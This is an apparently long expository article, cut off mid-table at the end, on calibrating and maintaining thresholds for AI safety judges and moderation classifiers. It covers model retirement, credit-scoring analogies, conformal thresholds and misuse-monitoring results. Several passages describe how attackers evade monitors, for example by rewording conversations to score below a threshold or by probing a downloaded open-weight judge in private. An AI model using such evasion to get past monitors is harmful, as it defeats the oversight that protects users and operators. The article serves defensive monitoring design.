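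Small changes in score can matter a lot when decisions depend on close comparisons. The original evaluation of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, compared it with older methods using their published scores. Rescoring the same text lowered UDDIA's worst-case toxicity (the highest score among 25 outputs for a prompt, averaged over prompts) from 33.2% to 23.6%. But the older methods' scores fell too, and UDDIA compared less favorably with them than it had in the original paper.

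Pozzobon and colleagues propose that maintainers of benchmarks like HELM keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that they rescore every time they add a model. If the control set's results change, the maintainers rescore all the earlier models too. A moderation team could use the same check to detect changes in its judge, but the check couldn't restore the old judge.

### The end of the service

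Jigsaw will shut down even the current version of the Perspective API on December 31, 2026, and won't help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for the closure.

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate LLMs in 61 of them, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training data in 29. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to recheck those scores or score new text on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. A platform replacing Perspective can run its new judge on the same snippets and compare the scores. But the archive can't recover the versions of Perspective behind older results, including the one that scored RealToxicityPrompts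 in 2020.

### Pinning OpenAI's moderation scores

Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service is free and returns a score for each category of harm. Hartmann and colleagues criticise it for offering only one model name, "omni-moderation-latest", when the model behind that name may change. In November 2026, OpenAI's guide still included the recalibration warning, and all its examples used that name.

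Operators can instead request a dated version by name to keep the model's behaviour consistent. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists one, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still described that version as the service's model in June 2026. The "latest" name had therefore probably pointed to the same model for about 20 months, so operators who ignored the warning had probably lost nothing by then.

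OpenAI promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". If OpenAI keeps that promise, pinning the model version will matter less. Outsiders can't test it until OpenAI releases a successor, and an operator can request the dated version with one line of code.

However, pinning a hosted judge only postpones the change. OpenAI's previous moderation model also had a numbered version, text-moderation-007. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that the company removed it on October 27, 2025, six months after giving notice, along with the names ending in "stable" and "latest". Operators who had pinned it had to switch judges anyway.

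### How long a pinned version lasts

Providers often retire general-purpose LLMs sooner. Going by the dates in their version names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months before Anthropic retired it on November 30, 2026, and GPT-5 will last 16 months before OpenAI shuts it down on December 11. Some versions last longer, such as a GPT-4o version from August 2024 that will reach 29 months.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days' notice, which is a short time to label new data, choose a threshold and test it. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but only three for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews. It gave three months' notice for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions that it will shut down in January 2027.

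Providers also differ in how they handle requests for a retired model. Requests to Anthropic fail. The operator notices quickly, but must have decided in advance whether to let messages through when the judge doesn't answer. Google has instead redirected some requests to newer models. On October 8, 2026, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reports that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. On Google's enterprise platform, though, requests for retired models typically return an error, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

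Redirecting requests to a different model is worse for a threshold than letting them fail, because the operator's settings file still lists the old judge and the threshold of 54.9 while another model produces the scores. The operator could catch this by rescoring a control set, but not by checking the settings file.

Decoding settings are becoming harder to pin too. To make a judge's scores more repeatable, operators have often set a low temperature, which reduces the randomness in a model's choice of words. The API version Anthropic released on October 21, 2026, rejects temperature and two related settings, and Google deprecated the same three in July. Without these settings, a pinned judge may give the same text different scores on different runs. Averaging several runs helps but multiplies the cost.

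An announced retirement is still much better than a silent change, because the operator knows the date and can run both judges side by side beforehand, as OpenAI recommends. But the operator needs a new threshold for the new judge, since the old one was right only for the retiring judge, and freezing provides no rule for choosing it.

### New kinds of abuse and changing traffic

A frozen judge also keeps making the same mistakes. If Jigsaw had frozen Perspective in 2020, the football club would still score 0.87 and the oddly spelled obscenity 0.21. Hartmann and colleagues strongly criticise the silent retraining but accept that new slurs and coded language justified updating the model.

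In the running example, suppose abusers adopt new code words and the average score of harmful conversations falls from 67.5 to 60. With the same judge and threshold of 54.9, recall drops from 80% to 63%. Rerunning old decisions would not reveal this drop, because the old conversations would still get their old scores.

An operator that freezes its judge and threshold can still update them by releasing a new judge, prompt and threshold as one tested package and keeping the old package on file for appeals. This delays updates, which is a serious problem when attackers adapt quickly. If Anthropic had kept Claude Fable 5's old cybersecurity classifier after Amazon's researchers got past it, the vulnerability would have remained. An operator can sometimes keep the main judge and add a second, narrower one for the new kind of abuse, although each extra judge adds more false flags.

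Harmless traffic also changes. Suppose the service in the example attracts many security professionals, whose legitimate questions resemble attacks, and the average score of harmless conversations rises from 20 to 25. At the threshold of 54.9, the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 2.3%, increasing false flags from 9,990 to about 23,100. Freezing the judge makes the cause easier to identify, but reviewers still have more than twice as many false flags to read.

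Freezing therefore works best where comparability matters most, as in research benchmarks and appeals. It works less well for a live filter that faces adaptive attackers or a changing user base.

### Judges that an operator can keep

The best solution to the retirement problem is a judge whose weights anyone can download. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open-weight models with clear versioning for new projects. An operator who stores the weights of a model such as Llama Guard can run the same judge indefinitely, with any decoding settings, and no provider can retrain it, withdraw it or redirect requests to another model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models available again at some point, but customers can't use them for now.

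The loss of accuracy may be small. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard, an open-weight model, with tuned thresholds came within a point of GPT-5's average F1 on responses. But the operator has to pay for its own hardware and maintenance.

Keeping the same weights holds only part of the judge constant. Hartmann and colleagues note that many open-weight guard models take their definition of harm from a prompt, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than providers tracked model versions. They cite EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source tool for testing language models, as a working alternative. Each test has a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change breaks comparability, and they record the date and a description of the change. An operator could do the same for every edit to a judge's prompt.

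Open weights also help attackers. Anyone who learns which judge a service uses can download it and try thousands of rewordings in private until one scores below the threshold. That rewording will keep working for as long as the operator keeps the judge frozen.

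## The case for fixing what a score means, as credit scoring does

An operator whose judge model is about to be retired needs a rule for choosing the next threshold. Lenders have such a rule because they replace their scoring models too. They convert each new model's output so that a given score always corresponds to the same odds of default. This lets them keep the same cut-off, the score below which they refuse a loan.

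The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank regulator's manual for examiners that includes text from 2007, gives an example. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 1% of accounts at the cut-off score will go bad. The bank can calibrate later scores so that accounts at that score still carry the same 1% risk. It then keeps getting customers of the same quality without changing the cut-off.

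The best argument for treating judges the same way is that the right threshold depends on how bad the operator considers each kind of error. An operator who thinks a miss is about 95 times as bad as a false flag should act at about a 1% chance of harm, whichever judge estimates that chance. Replacing the judge only changes which raw score corresponds to 1%.

### Points that double the odds

Lenders usually express risk as odds, the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Odds of 30 to 1 mean that one borrower in 31, or 3.2%, defaults. The documentation for Toad, a software library for building credit scorecards, gives the standard formula for turning odds into points:

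$$\text{score} = \text{offset} + \text{factor} \times \ln(\text{odds}), \qquad \text{factor} = \frac{\text{PDO}}{\ln 2}$$

PDO stands for "points to double the odds". Doubling the odds adds the same number of points anywhere on the scale because the formula uses a logarithm.

The lender chooses the PDO and one fixed point. Suppose it wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, with a PDO of 20. The factor is 20 / 0.693 = 28.85. The natural logarithm of 30 is 3.401, so the offset is 600 − 28.85 × 3.401 = 501.9. Every other score then has a definite meaning:

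| Score | Odds of repayment | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% |

A safety team can use the same formula with the odds of harm, so that higher scores mean more danger. The judge in the running example already fits it, because its two bell curves have the same width. The odds of harm double with every 3.3-point increase in its score. This is why the operator had to lower the threshold from 54.9 to 51.6 when the number of harmful conversations doubled. The threshold would also fall by about 3.3 points if the operator considered a miss twice as bad. A real judge's raw scores may not fit the formula, so the operator has to estimate the odds from labelled data.

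### Rescaling a replacement model

Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, show how lenders do this. They trained a machine-learning model on about 117,000 loans. Its raw output was a number between 0 and 1, and they wanted to convert it to the scale of an existing credit bureau score. They did so with about 20,000 loans that they had kept out of training:

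1. They sorted the loans by raw score and divided them into 20 groups of about 1,000.
2. For each group, they calculated the average raw score and the logarithm of the ratio of good loans to bad ones.
3. They fitted a line through the 20 points, which converts any raw score to log odds.
4. They put the log odds into the scaling formula, with constants from the existing score. Near 650 on that score there were 4.7 good loans for each bad one, and they took its PDO to be about 30.

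They also tried a cubic curve in step 3, and it matched the intended odds better:

| Converted score | Intended odds | Odds with a line | Odds with a cubic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 650 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 680 | 9.4 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

With the straight line, a lender using a cut-off of 650 would have been stricter than it intended, since borrowers at that score were safer than the old scale implied. But Sinay and colleagues appear to have measured the match on the same loans they used to fit the line and the curve, which favours the more flexible curve. They also count the cubic version's 347 distinct whole-number scores, instead of 227, as a benefit. This gives a lender more possible cut-offs, but it can't improve the ranking of borrowers, because both versions keep the order of the raw scores.

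An operator can follow the same steps with conversations instead of loans. Suppose a new judge in the running example gives harmless conversations an average score of 35 and harmful ones an average of 70, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. Matching the odds of harm gives the score mapping

$$\text{old-scale score} = 1.66 \times \text{new score} - 43.3$$

The mapping converts a new score of 59.2 to 54.9 on the old scale, where the threshold stays at 54.9. The system still acts at a 1% chance of harm. Because the new judge separates the two groups better, recall rises from 80% to 86% and the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.77%. If the operator had applied 54.9 to the new judge's raw scores instead, false flags would have risen from 9,990 to about 23,300.

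A mapping can't make up for a worse judge. If the replacement gave harmful conversations an average score of only 57.5 and otherwise scored like the old judge, a filter that acted at a 1% chance of harm would have a recall of 62% and a false-positive rate of 1.4%. The score would keep its meaning, but the filter would miss more harmful conversations and flag more harmless ones than before.

### How lenders choose a cut-off

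When a lender lowers its cut-off, it approves more borrowers, and the additional ones are riskier than those it already accepts. According to the FDIC, managers weigh the added revenue against the cost of the additional bad accounts, and often against marketing and customer service expenses too. If a good account earns $100 and a bad one loses $3,000, the lender breaks even at odds of 30 to 1, which is 600 on the scale above. If the loss rises to $6,000, the break-even odds are 60 to 1 and the cut-off moves to 620.

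Lenders use odds charts to find the odds at each score. Credit bureaus sell general charts, but the FDIC expects a bank to make its own once it has enough history, because the same score means different odds at different banks. In the manual's example, the bureau's chart shows that 1 in 20 customers at a given score will go bad, but 5 in 20 of the bank's customers do, so the bank's odds are 3 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. With a PDO of 20, the bank's customers at that score are as risky as customers who score about 53 points lower on the bureau's chart. A guard model's published calibration is like a bureau's chart because it describes someone else's traffic.

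Lenders often have separate models for different groups of customers, and scaling lets them read the results on one scale. Each of the three main credit bureaus had its own model for the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the US, and these models were designed to give a person the same or a similar score. A version for people with thin credit files added data such as rent and utility payments but kept the range and scaling of the classic score. Another version, NextGen, widened the range but kept the odds in each score interval the same. The FDIC adds that the cumulative odds, which are the odds for everyone above a given score, may still vary.

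A shared scale doesn't make one model suitable for everyone. The FDIC warns banks not to rely on models developed only for prime borrowers when lending to subprime ones. It also lets banks set different cut-offs for different populations and use "cut-off bands" in which a person reviews the application, much like the review band between two thresholds.

Lenders test a new "challenger" strategy on some accounts while keeping the existing "champion" strategy for the rest. Safety teams can make a closer comparison, because two judges can score the same conversation while only one triggers action. Labelling the conversations on which the judges disagree then shows which is right more often. But teams would have to let the new judge act on a share of live conversations to see how users react to its blocks, for example by rewording their requests.

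Lenders also log overrides, the cases in which staff approve someone below the cut-off or refuse someone above it. According to the FDIC, a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off, and it makes the scoring system's success hard to measure. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the OCC, which supervises US national banks, listed excessive overrides among the problems OCC examiners had found. It also listed banks' use of models on products, applicants or regions for which the models had been neither developed nor checked. For a safety filter, the equivalent log would record every flag that a reviewer or an appeal reversed, along with its score. The log would also provide labels without extra labelling work, though only for conversations that somebody reviewed.

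### US guidance on models that drift

For 15 years, the main US guidance on managing such models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the FDIC and the OCC issued the same text. The agencies also rescinded the OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

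Under the new guidance, banks should compare a model's output with what happened, a practice called outcomes analysis. If the model's errors stay outside limits the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop it. Banks should also monitor models as products, clients and markets change, and do further analysis before using a model for a new purpose. All of this also applies to vendors' models, even when the vendor won't share its code or data.

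This would be good advice for an operator using a hosted judge, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore probably doesn't cover an LLM judge at a bank, though it might cover a probe or another simple classifier. The Federal Reserve leaves each bank to decide, through its own governance, which controls to apply to excluded tools. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative ones.

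The guidance is also weaker than its role in banking might suggest. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

### Two credit scores on the same range

The US mortgage market is now adopting a second credit score on a very large scale. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, relied for decades on one score, Classic FICO. Since September 9, 2026, all approved lenders have been able to use a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, according to *Credit Scores* (2026), a page from the two companies' regulator, FHFA. Both scores run from 300 to 850. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that 37% of September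 applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore 4.0.

Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) set out the upfront fees that applied from September 9. For a loan to buy a home, covering between 75% and 80% of its value, they included:

| Fee | Classic FICO | VantageScore 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375% | 780 or more | 800 or more |
| 0.625% | 760–779 | 780–799 |
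| 0.875% | 740–759 | 760–779 |
| 1.25% | 720–739 | 740–759 |

In every row of Fannie Mae's fee table, the same fee required 20 more points on VantageScore 4.0 than on Classic FICO. On a $400,000 loan, a score of 770 meant a fee of $2,500 on Classic FICO and $3,500 on VantageScore 4.0. If the fees tracked risk, Fannie Mae was assuming that the two scores have the same PDO (points to double the odds) and differ only in their offset.

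The table lasted three weeks, until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adjusted their fees on September 30 to align them across the two scores. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) describes the pricing as unified, but the FHFA page doesn't explain how the fees were aligned. Even if both scores now share one fee table, that pricing decision wouldn't make a 770 on one score as risky as a 770 on the other.

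Other rules still treat the two scores differently. Since September 30, Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) has required mortgage insurers to use one table for Classic FICO and another for VantageScore 4.0 when they calculate how much capital to hold. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-06* (2026) requires lenders to keep using Classic FICO, with its minimum scores, for manually underwritten loans. In *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores*, Sinnock (2026) reported in June that participants in the mortgage-backed securities market were preparing comparisons with Classic FICO or setting interim policies until they had more data.

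Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published much of the data for such comparisons. In July 2024 they released VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans they had bought since April 2013, and they have since added newer loans. Analysts can see how many borrowers at each score later defaulted. An operator can make the same kind of comparison for a new judge by using it to rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items.

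Lenders can choose which of the two scores to use for each loan, which can bias the scores they submit even if a mapping puts both on one scale perfectly. A lender that sees both scores and submits the more favourable one will, on average, make the borrower look safer than they are, because it picks whichever score happens to err upwards. A safety team that ran two judges and acted on the lower score would have the same problem.

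### Turning a judge's scores into odds

Platt scaling is the simplest way to convert a judge's scores into probabilities. It assumes that the log odds of harm rise in a straight line with the score $s$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,s$$

The operator picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the human labels most likely. Platt scaling fits the same straight line that lenders use, but to individual items instead of groups. For the judge in the running example, $a$ is −16.1 and $b$ is 0.211, and dividing ln 2 by $b$ gives the PDO of 3.3 points. For a guard model that produces "safe" and "unsafe" logits, the gap between them is usually a better input than the score between 0 and 1, which squeezes large differences into a narrow range near each end.

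Isotonic regression replaces the straight-line assumption with a weaker one, that the chance of harm never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring one contains a smaller share of harmful items. Suppose 2 of 100 items scored around 40 are harmful, 5 of 100 around 50 and 4 of 100 around 60. The last two groups are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns both a probability of 4.5%. The resulting staircase can follow any rising curve. However, all items within a step have the same probability, so the operator can't use that probability to place a threshold between 50 and 60.

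Isotonic regression also needs more labels than Platt scaling, because each step depends only on nearby items. Suppose the operator labels 1,000 conversations that score close to the threshold, and 10 are harmful. The estimate is 1%, but the true figure could easily be from 0.5% to 1.8%. Platt scaling uses labels from the whole scale to estimate two numbers, so it does better with little data if the straight line is roughly right. If it isn't, the error may be largest at the low probabilities where safety thresholds often lie.

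Either method gives probabilities for the labelled set's base rate, so the operator still needs Elkan's correction for live traffic. Suppose half of the labelled set in the running example were harmful. An operator who wanted to act at a 1% chance of harm but skipped the correction would set the threshold at about 22 instead of 54.9.

Putting scores on the same range is much less useful than fixing what they mean. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rescale scores from several LLM judges and from humans to a 0–1 range to check how closely each judge matches the humans. This removes the difference between a five-point and a three-point scale. But a harsh judge and a lenient one can both use the full range, and a 0.5 from one will then mean something different from a 0.5 from the other.

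### A straight line or a neural network

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a simple and a flexible way to convert a judge's score to the score a trusted reference would give, on a scale from 1 to 5. The simple method fits a straight line, using Bayesian methods that also estimate the uncertainty in its slope and intercept. With 100 anchors (items scored by both the judge and the reference), the corrected score was 1.10 plus 0.86 times the raw score, so a raw 3 became about 3.7. The flexible method uses a small neural network that moves each score gradually from its raw value to a corrected one and can fit almost any smooth curve.

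Morandi tested both on 200 answers, after fitting them to 100 or 1,500 others. The last column measures how much the distribution of corrected scores differs from that of the reference scores, with 0 meaning no difference:

| Mapping | Anchors | Average error per item | Correlation with reference | Difference in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
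| Neural network | 100 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

With only 100 anchors, either mapping, a straight line or a neural network, roughly halved the average error. Adding more anchors kept improving the neural network but didn't help the straight line, which can only shift and stretch the scores.

Morandi recommends the straight line for small anchor sets, mainly because it matched the reference distribution better with 100 anchors. That evidence is weak. When Morandi repeated the straight-line test 50 times with new random draws, the difference in distribution averaged 0.060, about the same as the neural network's 0.058 in its only run. The neural network also had the lower average error with 100 anchors. A better reason to start with a straight line is that it has few parameters and an operator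 can easily see what it does. A slope near zero also warns the operator that the judge's scores barely track the reference and no mapping will help.

The test also favoured the neural network, because Morandi created the judge's scores by distorting the reference scores, and included a curved distortion that no straight line can undo. A real judge might have a simpler bias, or a messier one that depends on the topic. GPT-4 supplied the reference scores, which measured answer quality rather than safety.

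None of the measures in the table describes performance at a threshold, and a mapping that does well on all of them can still flag too few items. Both mappings predict the average reference score for items with a given raw score, and averages vary less than individual scores. If scores follow a normal curve and an operator flags everything more than two reference standard deviations below the mean, the reference scores would flag 2.3% of items. With a correlation of 0.896, the straight line's corrected scores would flag only 1.3%.

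The operator can fix this by converting the corrected score to a probability that the item qualifies for action. Suppose the policy calls for action whenever the reference score is below 2. With 100 anchors, Morandi's straight line left a typical error of 0.48 points, so an item with a corrected score of 2.5 has about a 15% chance of qualifying. The operator can then compare that 15% with the cost rule. This calculation assumes that errors are equally large across the scale, but in Morandi's data they grew towards both ends.

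### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

Lenders learn whether borrowers repay as part of their ordinary business, although they don't learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Their systems already record missed payments, whereas safety teams usually have to pay people to decide whether a conversation was harmful.

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, report that an annotator needed about 24 to 36 minutes to score one customer service conversation. At that pace, with one annotator per item, 100 anchors would take 40 to 60 hours and 1,500 would take 600 to 900 hours. These annotators scored twelve metrics and traced speech-recognition errors, so a single label on a short prompt should take much less time. But harmful conversations are rare, and finding enough of them adds to the work.

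Human labels also depend on who assigns them, unlike loan defaults. In one set of telecom conversations, three annotators counted how many turns an agent needed to recover from an error, and their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A mapping fitted to one annotator's labels would have given quite different results from one fitted to another's.

Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that an operator may need many mappings. They compared one annotator's average scores with those of two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. On a metric for how safely the agent handled irreversible actions, the annotator's average was 5.5 times GPT-4.1's in telecom conversations but only 1.4 times in retail ones. Multiplying GPT-4.1's retail average by the telecom ratio would give 2.6, but the annotator's actual retail average was 0.67. The judges also differed from each other. On a metric that penalises unnecessary requests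 for confirmation, GPT-4.1's average in one group of retail conversations was about twice the annotator's, while GPT-5's was about half. These are ratios of averages, so they don't show how well a mapping fitted to individual conversations would work, but a mapping made for one industry or judge can't be assumed to suit another.

Safety teams do have an advantage in speed, because they can label a conversation the day after it happens. FICO scores, by contrast, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the next 24 months, and Sinay and colleagues needed at least 18 months of history before they could call a loan good. The FDIC says scorecards could be considered antiquated by the time they go into use. Safety teams may need their speed, because they get less warning of change. The FHFA approved VantageScore 4.0 in October 2022, almost four years before all lenders could use it,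 while Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

The bigger difference is that attackers try to break the mapping's assumption that future items with a given score will resemble the labelled ones with that score. Suppose attackers reword 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in the running example so that their scores fall to around 40, with a standard deviation of 5. The chance of harm at a score of 40 rises from about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 880, but the mapping still gives 1 in 2,200. Almost all of the reworded conversations score below the threshold and pass.

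Borrowers can game a credit score too, but the bank notices if they default because it loses money. A company may never notice a successful attack on its safety filter. Operators can add their own testers' attacks to the anchor set, but this covers only attacks the testers have thought of.

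## The case for fixing the error rate instead of the number

Converting a judge's scores to odds of harm takes labelled examples of harmful conversations, which are rare and change as attackers adapt. The third view, that the false-positive rate should stay fixed, avoids most of that work. The operator chooses a tolerable rate, such as 1%, and adjusts the threshold to maintain it. If 1% of harmless conversations score above 54.9 this month and above 59.9 next month, the operator raises the threshold by five points.

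An operator needs little information to set a threshold for a target false-positive rate. The false-positive rate depends only on harmless items, and nearly all traffic is harmless. The judge can be badly calibrated, because the method uses only the order of the scores. The operator doesn't have to estimate the base rate or decide how many false flags a missed attack is worth.

A team can also choose the rate based on how many reviews it can handle, a limit hospitals face with alerts too. If reviewers have time for 5,000 false flags per million conversations, the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.5%. In the running example, that rate gives a threshold of 58.6 and a recall of 72%.

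### Taking the threshold from a ranked list

The procedure has four steps, where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate the operator will accept:

1. Collect $n$ harmless items that nobody used to train or tune the judge.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag any new item that scores above it.

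With 200 items and a target of 1%, $k$ is 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, rounded up to 199. The threshold is therefore the second-highest of the 200 scores.

If a new harmless item comes from the same source as the 200, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 201 among all 201 items, ignoring ties. It scores above the threshold only if it ranks 200th or 201st, which has a probability of 2/201, or just under 1%. Statisticians call this a conformal guarantee, and it holds for any judge and any distribution of scores.

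The guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. A change in traffic breaks this assumption, and so does training the judge on the calibration items, because the judge will probably give those items unusually low scores.

The target also sets the minimum number of harmless items, which is 99 for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target. At that minimum, the threshold is the highest of their scores. With fewer items, the formula gives a position past the end of the list.

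LLM judges tend to give round numbers, and the resulting tied scores can make a target error rate impossible to hit. Suppose eight of the 200 harmless items share the top score of 60. Flagging only scores above 60 catches none of the 200, and flagging scores of 60 or more catches 4%, so no threshold gives 1%. An operator can get finer scores by using the gap between a guard model's two logits or by averaging several runs.

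### How far the real rate can be from the target

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator could have drawn, but the operator has only one. With 200 items and a 5% target, the real false-positive rate has a 95% chance of being between about 2.4% and 8.2%.

In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues report errors of about this size. They built probes that detect unsafe requests about images, and used 264 to 343 harmless examples to set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate. On new images from the same benchmarks, the actual rates were between 2.2% and 6.7%.

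The relative error is larger for stricter targets. With 200 harmless items and a 1% target, the real rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. In the running example, that is between about 1,200 and 27,500 false flags, which is too wide a range for planning a review team. With 10,000 items, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%.

An operator who needs more protection against an unlucky sample can use a higher position in the list. For a 5% target and 200 items, the formula gives the 191st score. Using the 196th instead keeps the real false-positive rate below 5% with about 97% confidence, but it lowers the average rate to 2.5%, half of what the target allows, and so reduces recall.

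### Judges that abstain when uncertain

The same method can control other kinds of error. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies it to LLM judges that check whether answers to factual questions are correct. The judge gives each verdict an uncertainty score, and the system accepts only verdicts with scores at or below a threshold, which is chosen to limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

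They first run the judge on questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the accepted verdicts, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $w$. The observed error rate $w/m$ could be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit for the true rate with the Clopper–Pearson method:

$$R_{\text{upper}} = \text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\; w+1,\; m-w)$$

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, which most statistics software includes, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit. If 12 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong and $\delta$ is 5%, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9.6%. That threshold would be acceptable to an operator who tolerates 10% errors, but it would not be if 13 verdicts were wrong. The operator wants the acceptable threshold that accepts the most verdicts.

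When the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web and runs the judge again with the results. A second threshold determines whether the system accepts the new verdict or abstains and marks the case for human review. Badshah and colleagues tested the system on four sets of factual questions. It kept errors at the target rate and accepted many more verdicts than either stage did alone. With a target error rate of 20%, it accepted one judge's verdicts on about 45% of the cases in one question set without a search.

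Strictly speaking, the guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds chosen in advance. An operator who tries thousands of pairs and keeps the best one may pick a pair that performed well on the calibration data by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version, which divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs tried.

A safety team couldn't use the same error target, because harm is so rare. In the running example, a judge that confidently called every conversation safe would be wrong 0.1% of the time, so it would meet a 1% error target without catching any harm. The team would need to limit the share of harmful conversations that the judge confidently calls safe, and would need labelled harmful conversations to measure that share.

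Abstaining also helps only if the judge is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, and guard models often aren't. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on formats that most of them had not seen in training, such as logs of an AI agent's actions. Every public guard model they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. They note that overconfident mistakes let harmful content through without review, and that underconfident correct verdicts fill the review queue.

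Calibration errors of that size don't break the statistical guarantee if the operator sets the threshold on labelled items in the new format, but the judge may abstain so often that it saves little work. Pham and colleagues had more success with retraining. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats and trained a small guard model on them, which lowered its calibration error on unfamiliar formats by an average of 35 points.

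### Self-assessment at a 1% false-positive rate

Anthropic uses a fixed false-positive rate to report how well a new monitoring method works. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, in which Claude assesses the safety of its own conversations. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction asking for an assessment. The assessment records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

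With Claude Fable 5 and a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The method needs little computation, because the system has already processed the conversation and Claude writes only a few more words. According to Zhang, Xia and colleagues, since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

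The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, which may differ from recall on truly harmful conversations. An attack that both systems miss doesn't lower the figure. If self-assessment catches an attack that the stronger classifier missed, that presumably counts as a false positive. Since self-assessment has found misuse that other methods missed, its real false-positive rate may be somewhat below 1%.

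Fixing the false-positive rate makes the figures easier to interpret, because catching 94% of high-priority conversations would mean little if the monitor also flagged a third of all traffic. A fixed rate also lets Anthropic compare one Claude model with the next consistently, even if the models use the priority scale differently. But a 1% rate still leaves a lot to review when there are very many conversations. If the stronger classifier flagged one conversation in a thousand, self-assessment would raise nearly 13 false flags for every flag the classifier agreed with. Reviewers would rely on the priority score to decide what to read first.

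### When harmless traffic differs from the calibration set

A threshold set for a 1% or 5% false-positive rate keeps that rate only while harmless traffic resembles the harmless items used to calibrate it. Developers often calibrate on curated prompts because these are easy to get and already labeled. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such thresholds work on prompts from real users.

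They studied four detectors that use an LLM's internal activity to spot jailbreak prompts, along with a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is (windowed perplexity). They ran each detector with four LLMs. They set each threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which people had sent to a real chatbot. The false-positive rates were:

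| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
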